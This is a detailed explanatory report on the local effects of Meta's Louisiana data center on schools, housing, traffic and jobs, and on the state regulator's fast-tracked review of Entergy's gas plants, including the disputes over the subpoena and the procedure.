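The money does not pay for buildings or books. On 12 December 2026 voters will decide whether to renew a half-percent sales tax and a property tax for the schools. Richland Parish School Board (2026) explains that these are the only taxes it can use to maintain and operate the schools, since all its others go to specific purposes such as salaries and safety. The district is asking residents to keep paying for repairs, classroom supplies and utility bills six months after it paid some teachers a $50,000 bonus. The workers' own shopping in the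 parish does add to the revenue from the half-percent tax.

Officials expect the bonuses to shrink eventually because a company pays sales tax once, when it buys something. Scott Franklin of the parish chamber of commerce told the Wall Street Journal that "sales tax at that level may be somewhat temporary". The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing the Shreveport Times, reported that collections should keep growing for three to five years during construction, but that another round of such large bonuses is not certain.

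After construction, the income could collapse or merely become irregular, depending on what the 1 percent tax covers. A Meta spokesperson told Goldman that the parish gets a portion of the sales tax on construction materials. If the parish gets nothing from other purchases, the income will mostly end with construction. Lake writes more broadly that Meta pays 1 percent on its purchases. If these include computers, the $35 billion of chips in the published tax estimate for the original campus would bring the parish $350 million, nearly 16 times Meta's payment in May, and the parish would collect more whenever Meta replaced the chips. Franklin's caution fits the narrower interpretation better. Meta's payments in place of property tax will continue after construction, but they are separate from the bonus tax.

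### Rents and RV parks

The parish did not have enough housing for thousands of temporary workers. Many live in recreational vehicles, and landowners across the area have opened RV parks. DPR hired Mammoth Industries to build a 130-acre complex near the site with modular housing, a dining hall, sports areas and more than 300 RV spaces. The housing contract runs through December 2028.

Some residents benefit from this demand. Kayla Caskey's family opened a 12-space park on land that had belonged to her grandparents, and it filled quickly. She expects it may "just be land out there again" after the workers leave. The business was still booming at the start of December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s $50 Billion Louisiana Data Center Reshapes Northeast Region*.

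The RV parks can overwhelm neighbors. Goldman visited a mile-long dead-end road that until recently had only eight houses. Developers were building two parks there with room for up to 700 vehicles, some of them right beside the houses.

Renters are in a worse position. Lee Brown, the parish assessor, told Richland Today that landlords' asking rents were "really keeping us busy". Erika James grew up in the parish and lives with her husband and two children in a Monroe mobile home park, where a sign outside welcomed Meta workers. She told Goldman that the rent had gone up several times in six months. In March 2026, after paying one day late, the family got a notice to leave within five days. James's husband called the property owner, who reportedly said that the decision came from above and that the park needed to make room for other tenants.

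The family paid an "eviction fee" and stayed, but then learned that the park would not renew any leases. Theirs was due to end in April. "There is nowhere to go if you can't pay triple prices," James said.

This is one family's account, from a city outside the parish. Lake's later mention of attempted evictions relies on the same reporting, so it is not evidence of more cases. Still, a refusal to renew any leases would affect everyone in that park, and Brown's comment is independent evidence that rents in the parish were rising. There is too little public data to say how many people have had to move.

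The pressure on housing could last much longer than first expected. Meta's workforce was to peak at 5,000 in mid-2026. The expansion raises the planned peak to 7,500. Construction could continue until 2036, seven years after the contract for Mammoth's complex expires.

Homeowners don't yet know whether their property taxes will rise. Some land near the site has sold at unusually high prices, which Brown so far treats as outliers. If such prices become normal, Brown may have to value property near the site separately from the rest of the parish. The next reassessment is in 2028. Louisiana exempts the first $75,000 of a primary home's value from parish property tax, so owners of cheaper houses have some protection.

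### Traffic, light and noise

Trucks arrive at Holly Ridge before sunrise, and residents say they throw up rocks that have damaged cars. Moneywise reported that crashes were increasing. Machinery runs day and night. Dewanna Sanders, who lives about three miles from the site, can see its glow from the front steps and says "it's lit up like New York City".

Sanders thinks the project will probably be good for the area in the long run, and the family's businesses have gained from it, but Sanders cried when Meta announced it. Several buyers have made offers for the family's 600 acres. "But where are you going to go?" Sanders asked. "This is home." Tim Allen, a children's pastor whose taco restaurant caters for the construction crews, also complains of "lights and noise, day and night", though he hopes the project will give young people a reason to stay.

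### Decisions made before residents knew

Several residents told Goldman they felt sidelined because officials had made most of the decisions about land use, tax breaks and infrastructure before people understood how big the project was. The record supports them, since officials worked under nondisclosure agreements in 2024 and Meta later bought land for an expansion it had not yet confirmed.

Opinion in the parish also divides partly along racial lines. *Meta's $250B Louisiana Data Center Is the Most Expensive in U.S* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that White and Black churches there see the project very differently. *Meta's Data Center Will Be the Biggest in the U.S* (Mahoney, 2026) describes residents' fears that the jobs are not reaching the nearby majority-Black towns. Whether the fears are justified is difficult to check because state regulators have allowed Meta to keep its detailed job figures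 confidential.

Friday Ellis, the mayor of Monroe, grew up in Richland Parish, where his father sharecropped. He strongly supports the project but says that people distrust it because of a long history of broken promises. "For years, they've been ignored," he told Goldman.

Rob Cleveland, who leads Grow NELA, calls complaints about traffic and housing "completely valid and understandable". But he says the site had been on the market as industrial land for more than two decades, and that people should celebrate the result instead of complaining about it. His point about the land's history applies only to the original Holly Ridge site, not to complaints from people who live beside the new RV parks or the land Meta bought later.

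Officials and Meta have done more about some complaints than others. Road funding could eventually ease the traffic, and the worker complex takes some pressure off rents. But Meta's July announcement, which lists its spending on schools, roads, water and training, includes nothing for tenants who have lost their homes or can no longer afford them.

### Temporary jobs and permanent ones

About 3,700 people were working on the project in early 2026. Meta has not published how many of them already lived in the area, but the demand for RV spaces suggests a large share came from elsewhere. Cleveland calls complaints about short-term work "silly" and says several thousand jobs have already arrived. He also says car factories with 3,000 permanent jobs "don't really exist anymore", and that the region would not have enough workers for one anyway.

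The estimates of permanent employment have changed several times:

| Source of the estimate | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|
| Entergy's application for the first gas plants | 300 to 500 |
| Meta, December 2024 and December 2025 | 500 or more |
| An undated state project page | 800 or more |
| Meta, July 2026 | more than 1,000 |

The state figure is from Louisiana Economic Development. According to *Quiet Louisiana parish on edge over Meta's plans* (Wright, 2026), Governor Landry also expects nearly 1,900 indirect jobs. These would be at other companies, so Meta cannot promise them.

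In 404 Media's *"A Black Hole of Energy Use"*, Meta said it based its original estimate of 500 jobs on the size of the buildings, and that many of its other data centers employ more than 300 people. The original plan had 4 million square feet, or one job for every 8,000 square feet. The new plan's estimate is slightly more cautious, at one job for every 10,000. Logan Burke of the Alliance for Affordable Energy doubted even the original 500, saying, "Show me a data center that has that level of employment."

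A state spokesperson told 404 Media that Meta was "contractually obligated" to employ at least 500 people to receive its incentives. Meta would not say whether its job commitments were binding. The known terms are weaker than the spokesperson described. The sales tax exemption requires only 50 jobs, and the property tax agreements let Meta hire fewer people than planned if it accepts a smaller tax reduction.

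In the second phase, Meta would get a 60 percent property tax reduction for 300 jobs and an 80 percent reduction for 500. The extra 200 employees would cost $18.6 million a year in wages at the minimum average salary of about $93,000. The additional tax savings would exceed that if the ordinary property tax on the second phase were above $93 million a year, which is about 0.4 percent of $23 billion, the minimum the expansion adds to the earlier budget. Meta would then have a good financial reason to hire all 500, even if it needed fewer.

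The promise of 1,000 jobs is therefore a target with financial terms, and Meta has until the mid-2030s to meet it. If Meta does, the campus will have about one permanent worker for every seven or eight construction workers employed at the peak. The permanent workers do not have to come from Richland Parish.

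## December 2025 to December 2026: the fast-track review of the power plan

The Public Service Commission plans to vote on Entergy's seven new gas plants on 16 December 2026, at a meeting in Shreveport. It is using a faster procedure, the Lightning Initiative, which the commissioners adopted a year earlier. Opponents argue that the commission violated the state constitution when it adopted the procedure, and they have asked a judge to stop the vote.

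### The ordinary review

The review of a new power plant in Louisiana normally has five steps.

1. The utility invites other suppliers to bid and compares their offers with its own plan.
2. It applies to the commission, which publishes a notice in its Official Bulletin. Consumer groups, companies and others can then join the case as intervenors.
3. The utility, the commission's staff and the intervenors request information from one another and file testimony. An administrative law judge from the commission's hearings division hears the evidence.
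4. The judge recommends a decision.
5. The five commissioners vote. They do not have to follow the recommendation.

The bidding rule is about 20 years old. Randy Young of the Louisiana Energy Users Group, which represents large industrial customers, told the commissioners in December 2025 that its objective is reliable power at the lowest reasonable cost. A utility could already ask for an exemption, as Entergy did for its first three Meta plants, but it had to argue for one, and the commissioners saw the whole case before they decided.

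### What the Lightning Initiative changes

Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan proposed the initiative to support Governor Landry's Lightning Speed Initiative, which asks state agencies to work faster for major employers. The Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from December 17, 2025 Open Session* (2025) contain the full text. A utility can skip the bidding if it proves it meets five conditions. The table compares these conditions with Entergy's contract with Evest, the Meta subsidiary in the second power case.

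| Condition | Entergy's plan for Meta |
|---|---|
| A signed contract with a customer that wants its first power within five years | Contract starts in 2028 |
| The utility would be short of power for the customer without the new plants | Depends on Meta's forecast of its own demand |
| A letter of support from the head of Louisiana Economic Development | The department helped bring Meta to the state |
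| A contract of at least 15 years, with an option to renew | 20 years |
| Fixed payments that cover at least half of the plants' fixed costs during the contract | Entergy says Meta's minimum charge covers the full cost |

The commission's staff must also try to bring the application to a vote within eight months. The commissioners can still reject a plant that does not serve the public interest, and they can still review later whether the utility built it prudently.

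None of the five conditions concerns whether the plants are the cheapest way to supply the customer. The commissioners could consider this when they judge the public interest, but without bids they would have less to compare with the utility's plan.

The payment condition is also much weaker than Meta's own terms. In the earlier example of a $1 billion plant with a 30-year life and a 7 percent return, customers pay about $2.1 billion in total, including $1.3 billion in the first 15 years. A customer paying only the minimum would cover half of that $1.3 billion, or about 31 percent of the total. Meta's first contract would cover about 63 percent on the same assumptions. The weaker condition matters less for Hyperion than for later projects, whose customers could ask for the minimum.

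### The vote of 17 December 2025

The agenda for the December meeting described the item only as "Directive on Commission's Lightning Initiative." Commissioner Davante Lewis later said that the item appeared on the agenda 48 hours before the vote and that commissioners received the text minutes before voting. A member of the commission's staff read the text aloud at the meeting, and three people commented on it.

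Logan Burke of the Alliance for Affordable Energy said competitive bids were meant to get customers a reasonable deal, not to slow a project down. She thought the new conditions would take the commission "from the Meta floor to a basement", according to a Louisiana Public Service Commission transcript.

Young welcomed economic development but asked for three changes. He wanted contracts to last as long as the new plants, unless a utility could show that other protections were good enough, and he wanted the customer to pay the plants' full cost during the contract instead of half. He also proposed a 90-day discussion of protections for existing customers, which he called "lightning protections". Coussan had already raised the minimum contract from ten years to 15. The commission did not adopt the full-cost requirement or the 90-day discussion.

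Young had sent the commissioners a letter with suggested edits in the preceding days, so at least one group outside the commission had seen a draft, though most of the public had not.

Coussan argued that regulators should consider jobs as well as rates, because people need work to pay their bills. He said Louisiana had been last in too many things for too long and could review projects faster without giving up its protections. The directive passed 4 to 1, with Lewis opposed.

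Lewis then proposed that the commission write general rules for very large electricity customers, covering minimum bills, cost caps and ways for them to use less power when the grid is under strain. The other commissioners postponed the proposal until January, so the fast track took effect before the commission had started work on the general rules.

### The vote of 15 April 2026

Entergy applied under the new procedure on 25 March 2026. On 2 April it also asked the commissioners to let the administrative law judge gather evidence without recommending a decision. The December directive does not mention the judge's recommendation, so this was a separate request. Entergy wanted a final vote on 18 November.

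The commissioners took up the request on 15 April, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *LPSC B&E Open Session* (2026). Staff made no recommendation but suggested a December vote if the commissioners agreed, because the November meeting was slightly less than eight months after the application. Foster Campbell moved to hold the vote on 16 December and skip the judge's recommendation.

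Alaina DiLaura of the Alliance for Affordable Energy objected that the application alone was 1,200 pages long. She wanted an independent review of how seven more gas plants would affect the grid, Entergy's existing plants and customers' exposure to gas prices. She also thought a full analysis might show that other customers should get more from the deal than Entergy had promised.

Coussan replied that "only in government is eight months rushed" and noted that state legislators make important decisions in sessions of 60 to 90 days. Campbell recalled that the state senate had sometimes passed 50 bills in a day. Neither comparison is very reassuring, because legislators can amend a bad law the next year, while customers may pay for a power plant for decades.

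Eric Skrmetta, the commission's chairman, said the staff and their consultants had learned from the first Meta case how to do the analysis more quickly. The commission also approved up to $998,000 that day for the law firm Fishman Haygood, which had worked on that case.

Larry Hand, the Entergy vice president, stressed that the vote covered only the schedule. Entergy would still have to prove that it met all five conditions, and opponents could still request information and challenge its evidence.

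Lewis did not rule out skipping the judge's recommendation but thought it was too early to decide. When the commissioners chose not to wait for the judge in 2025, they already had a settlement supported by several parties. In April 2026 they did not know which issues the parties would disagree about. An independent assessment of the parties' evidence would be more useful if they disagreed more. The motion passed 4 to 1, with Lewis again opposed.

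At the same meeting the commission told its staff to draft a rule requiring intervenors to disclose how much of their money comes from outside Louisiana, and any support from China, North Korea, Russia or Iran. Those that failed to comply could lose the right to take part in cases. The Alliance said it supported transparency but warned that such a rule could raise constitutional problems over donors' privacy.

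### How much time the fast track saves

The first Meta application took 294 days from filing to vote. The second will take 266 days if the commission votes on schedule, four weeks less, even though it covers more than twice as many plants. This comparison understates how fast the second review is, because the commission had already shortened the first by about two months and exempted Entergy from bidding.

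Most of the time saved comes from not inviting bids, a step that Hand said in 2025 would have added a year. Supporters can reasonably argue that a year matters to a company choosing between states. But Meta had already begun to build in Richland Parish and had bought land for an expansion, so it was less likely than such a company to leave over a delay.

Opponents filed their testimony on 31 July, about four months after Entergy applied, so they had less than the full eight months to prepare it. Susan Stevens Miller, the Earthjustice lawyer who represents the Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Louisiana Radio Network that compressed timelines make it harder to analyze evidence and judge long-term effects.

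Burke cited Little Gypsy, an Entergy gas plant in Montz, as an example of a mistake that customers could not undo. She told WRKF (*Entergy wants to fast-track $21B Meta deal*, 2026) that Entergy spent about $300 million on converting the plant to coal before abandoning the work in 2009, and still recovered more than $200 million from customers. Burke said that once the commission had found an investment prudent, the decision was very hard to reverse.

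### The elections

Entergy's original date of 18 November and the 16 December date both fall after the autumn elections but before the newly elected commissioners take office in January. Skrmetta and Campbell, who voted for the fast track in December and April, are leaving the commission at the end of the year because of term limits.

Lewis told WRKF he thinks Entergy and Meta intentionally timed their agreement to get a vote in this period. Burke also objected to a decision by commissioners who were about to leave office. They will not have to answer to voters for it, although its effects could last for decades.

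The timing alone is weak evidence of intent. A vote eight months after a March application would fall in November anyway, and Lewis himself had pushed for December because the case was so complex. A new commission might not decide differently. Lewis is staying, and so are Coussan and Francis, who supported the fast track in April. If those two also backed the plants, Entergy would need only one vote from the two new members.

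### The executive secretary's nondisclosure agreement

Brandon Frey, the commission's executive secretary, signed a nondisclosure agreement with Louisiana Economic Development on 24 July, apparently in 2025. WRKF reported the agreement in April 2026. Lewis said he had not known about it.

The department said the agreement applied only to Frey personally. William Most, a lawyer who has followed the case and reviewed the agreement, called that answer "a flat untruth — bordering on an outright lie". The agreement's opening paragraph names the commission as a party, which supports Most's reading. It does not settle whether Frey had the authority to commit the five elected commissioners, at least one of whom had never heard of the agreement. Frey did not respond to WRKF's request for comment.

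State officials had signed similar agreements during the negotiations of 2024, but most of them were trying to attract the project, while the commission has to judge independently whether the power plan is good for the public. Frey does not vote on the plan, but he is a senior member of the staff that advises the commissioners who do. An agreement that kept him from sharing relevant information with them would be a serious problem, much more so than one that only protected Meta's trade secrets.

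### Entergy's edits to commissioners' motions

On 11 August, Hawkins (2026) reported in *Tracked changes* that Larry Hand had twice written or suggested changes to commissioners' motions supporting projects for Meta and Hyundai. The report relied on data obtained by the Gulf States Newsroom, a group of public radio stations, and its headline called Hand a ghostwriter.

Hand represents Entergy before the commission and has been its main public advocate in both Meta cases. Lawyers often give judges draft orders, but the other side normally sees the draft and can respond. If Hand sent his wording to commissioners privately, opponents had no chance to respond. It would also be less serious if he only corrected a date than if he wrote the terms of an approval.

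Industrial customers had also sent commissioners suggested wording for the Lightning Initiative, and Young openly discussed his letter at the December meeting. Hand's edits are a concern because the public learned of them from journalists.

### The subpoena

The next day the commissioners ruled on a six-week-old dispute over whether Meta would have to hand over information about jobs and electricity demand.

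- **29 June:** The Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists asked for a subpoena covering five kinds of documents. Entergy and the commission's staff opposed it.
- **10 July:** The administrative law judge, Melanie Verzwyvelt, granted two of the five requests. One covered Meta's expected investment and permanent jobs, and the other covered the analysis behind its forecast of electricity demand.
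- **14 July:** Meta, which is not a party to the case, asked the commissioners to review the ruling.
- **29 July:** Verzwyvelt heard Meta's arguments. She then referred the dispute to the full commission, as Hawkins (2026), in *Judge sends Meta subpoena fight to full Public Service Commission*, reported.
- **6 August:** She refused a separate request from Meta to cancel the subpoena.
- **12 August:** The commissioners overturned her ruling.

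Meta argued that the information was commercially sensitive and that collecting it would be burdensome. Miller replied that the case already had a confidentiality agreement to protect such material. She told the commissioners that Verzwyvelt had asked Meta how to narrow the requests and that Meta had refused to discuss it. She also said the judge had found that Meta had not shown how sensitive the information was.

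Miller said the two groups needed the jobs data because economic development was the only public benefit Entergy claimed for the project. They needed the demand data because Meta's demand was the reason for building seven plants. They had asked for similar information in the first Meta case, but the judge ruled that they had asked too late. This time they asked more than three months before the hearing planned for October.

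Coussan thought the public could already learn about the jobs from news reports and from development officials' testimony in August 2025. He said the groups were seeking "more granular data", which he did not consider appropriate to the commission's role. When Miller distinguished permanent jobs from construction work, Coussan replied that ten years of construction was not short-term. Mike Francis asked Miller whether she had tried the governor's office or Louisiana Economic Development. She had not asked either one herself but understood that they did not have the figures. She said she needed the information as evidence in this case.

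Coussan's reply does not address the second request. News reports about restaurants and contractors cannot show whether Meta's demand forecast is sound, and that forecast helps determine whether Entergy meets the Lightning Initiative's condition on a power shortage. Entergy has said it relied on the best information Meta provided. The subpoena would have let the groups' experts check the analysis behind that information.

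Skrmetta first proposed postponing the matter until September. Lewis objected that a delay would give Meta another chance to argue that the hearing was too close, and complained that "speed cannot only be used when it values Entergy and Meta." Coussan agreed to decide that day but moved to reverse the judge's ruling, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission. McEwen (2026) reported in *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* that the motion passed 3 to 1, with Campbell absent for health reasons. Lewis cast the only vote against it.

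The commissioners were due to consider a separate dispute in September over Entergy's restricted documents, which Burke and nine other people in the case still could not see.

### Wider protections for ratepayers

Governor Landry's new conditions for the sales tax exemption also call for data center developers to protect existing electricity customers. But the conditions do not determine what rates the commission approves, and they seem unlikely to bind Meta, which already has its exemption.

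Rules from the commission itself would be more useful. Lewis's proposal for a general policy on large customers returned to the agenda in January (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2026). The commission later began work on a policy but had not issued an order as of August. *Louisiana PSC weighs outside counsel as large load questions grow* (Arceneaux, 2026) reported that in September the commission was considering whether to hire Fishman Haygood for advice on large customers more generally. If the commission approves Entergy's plan before it finishes the rules, other customers will depend mainly on the protections in Meta's contract and any conditions of the approval.

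### The legal challenge

In August, William Most, writing on behalf of the Alliance for Affordable Energy, asked the commission to withdraw the Lightning Initiative. His letter, *Constitutionality of the PSC’s Lightning Directive* (2026), relies on a 1977 Louisiana Supreme Court decision. The court held that the state constitution requires the commission to use reasonable procedures when it changes a rule, including notice of the proposed change and a reasonable opportunity for interested people to submit information or opinions. A change made without these is "invalid and of no effect."

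Most argues that the agenda gave no real notice because no Lightning Initiative existed before the meeting and the item did not mention bidding. The commission had not published the proposal in its Official Bulletin. In a 1983 case, the court accepted publication there before a meeting as sufficient notice.

He also points to confusion about what the commissioners had adopted. On the day of the vote, the commission's executive counsel, Kathryn Bowman, said a special order would record the change, which would last until the commission undid it. A month later, Most writes, she told Burke there would be no order because the change was "a directive", not an amendment. Yet Coussan's text is headed "LPSC Lightning Amendment to the General Order".

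Landowners accused Entergy of threatening to use eminent domain, the power to take private land for a public purpose in return for compensation (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy wants their land for Meta’s power lines*). On 9 November, they and a group of community advocates sued the commission over the fast-track procedure (WBRZ, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Louisiana PSC fast-track rule for AI data centers*; WBRZ, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Landry-backed 'lightning' speed approval for data center power projects*).

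In a separate case, Entergy is asking a court to make landowners in Lincoln Parish give up property rights they have not agreed to sell. Hawkins (2026) reported Entergy's argument that the lines serve the public in *Entergy says Meta power lines serve ‘public purpose’ in Lincoln Parish*. A lawsuit over the commission's procedure matters to landowners because Entergy may cite the commission's approval of a project as evidence that the project serves a public purpose.

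By 2 December, opponents had asked a judge to stop the vote on the seven plants, arguing that the commission adopted the fast track without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). No ruling had been reported by 5 December.

The claim looks fairly strong because the directive changed when utilities have to seek bids, and most people could not have learned that from five words on an agenda. The commission might answer that it only gave instructions to its staff, or that people could comment at the meeting. It could also cite Young's letter as evidence that interested groups knew about the proposal, but a draft that reached some large customers is a poor substitute for public notice.

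Even if the claim succeeds, a judge might let the commission vote and consider the legality of the procedure afterward, because the commission has published notice of Entergy's application and let opponents file evidence.

### What the vote and the lawsuit could change

The decision concerns the power for the 3 GW beyond the data center's first phase. None of the possible outcomes would directly affect the first three gas plants, which the commission approved before it adopted the Lightning Initiative. Meta could still open the first phase of about 2 GW.

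If the vote goes ahead and the commission approves all seven plants, Entergy can try to open the first two by April 2030. But the lawsuit could continue, and a later ruling against the fast track could put the approval in doubt. The commission could reduce this risk by also finding that Entergy deserves an ordinary exemption from bidding, as it found in 2025.

The commission could instead approve only the first two Richland Parish plants and wait for better evidence of Meta's demand, as Burgess proposed on behalf of the opponents. Meta could then start expanding, but it would be less certain of power for the later buildings. If the commission rejected the whole plan, Entergy would need another way to supply them, and the expansion would probably take longer.

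A court order stopping the vote could leave the decision to the commissioners who serve from January. If they accepted the evidence already gathered and granted an ordinary exemption, the delay might be only a few months. If they required competitive bids, the delay could be about a year, based on Hand's earlier estimate, which would push the first two plants back to around April 2031. Bids might also show whether Meta's power could cost less, or whether Entergy could supply it with fewer than seven gas plants.
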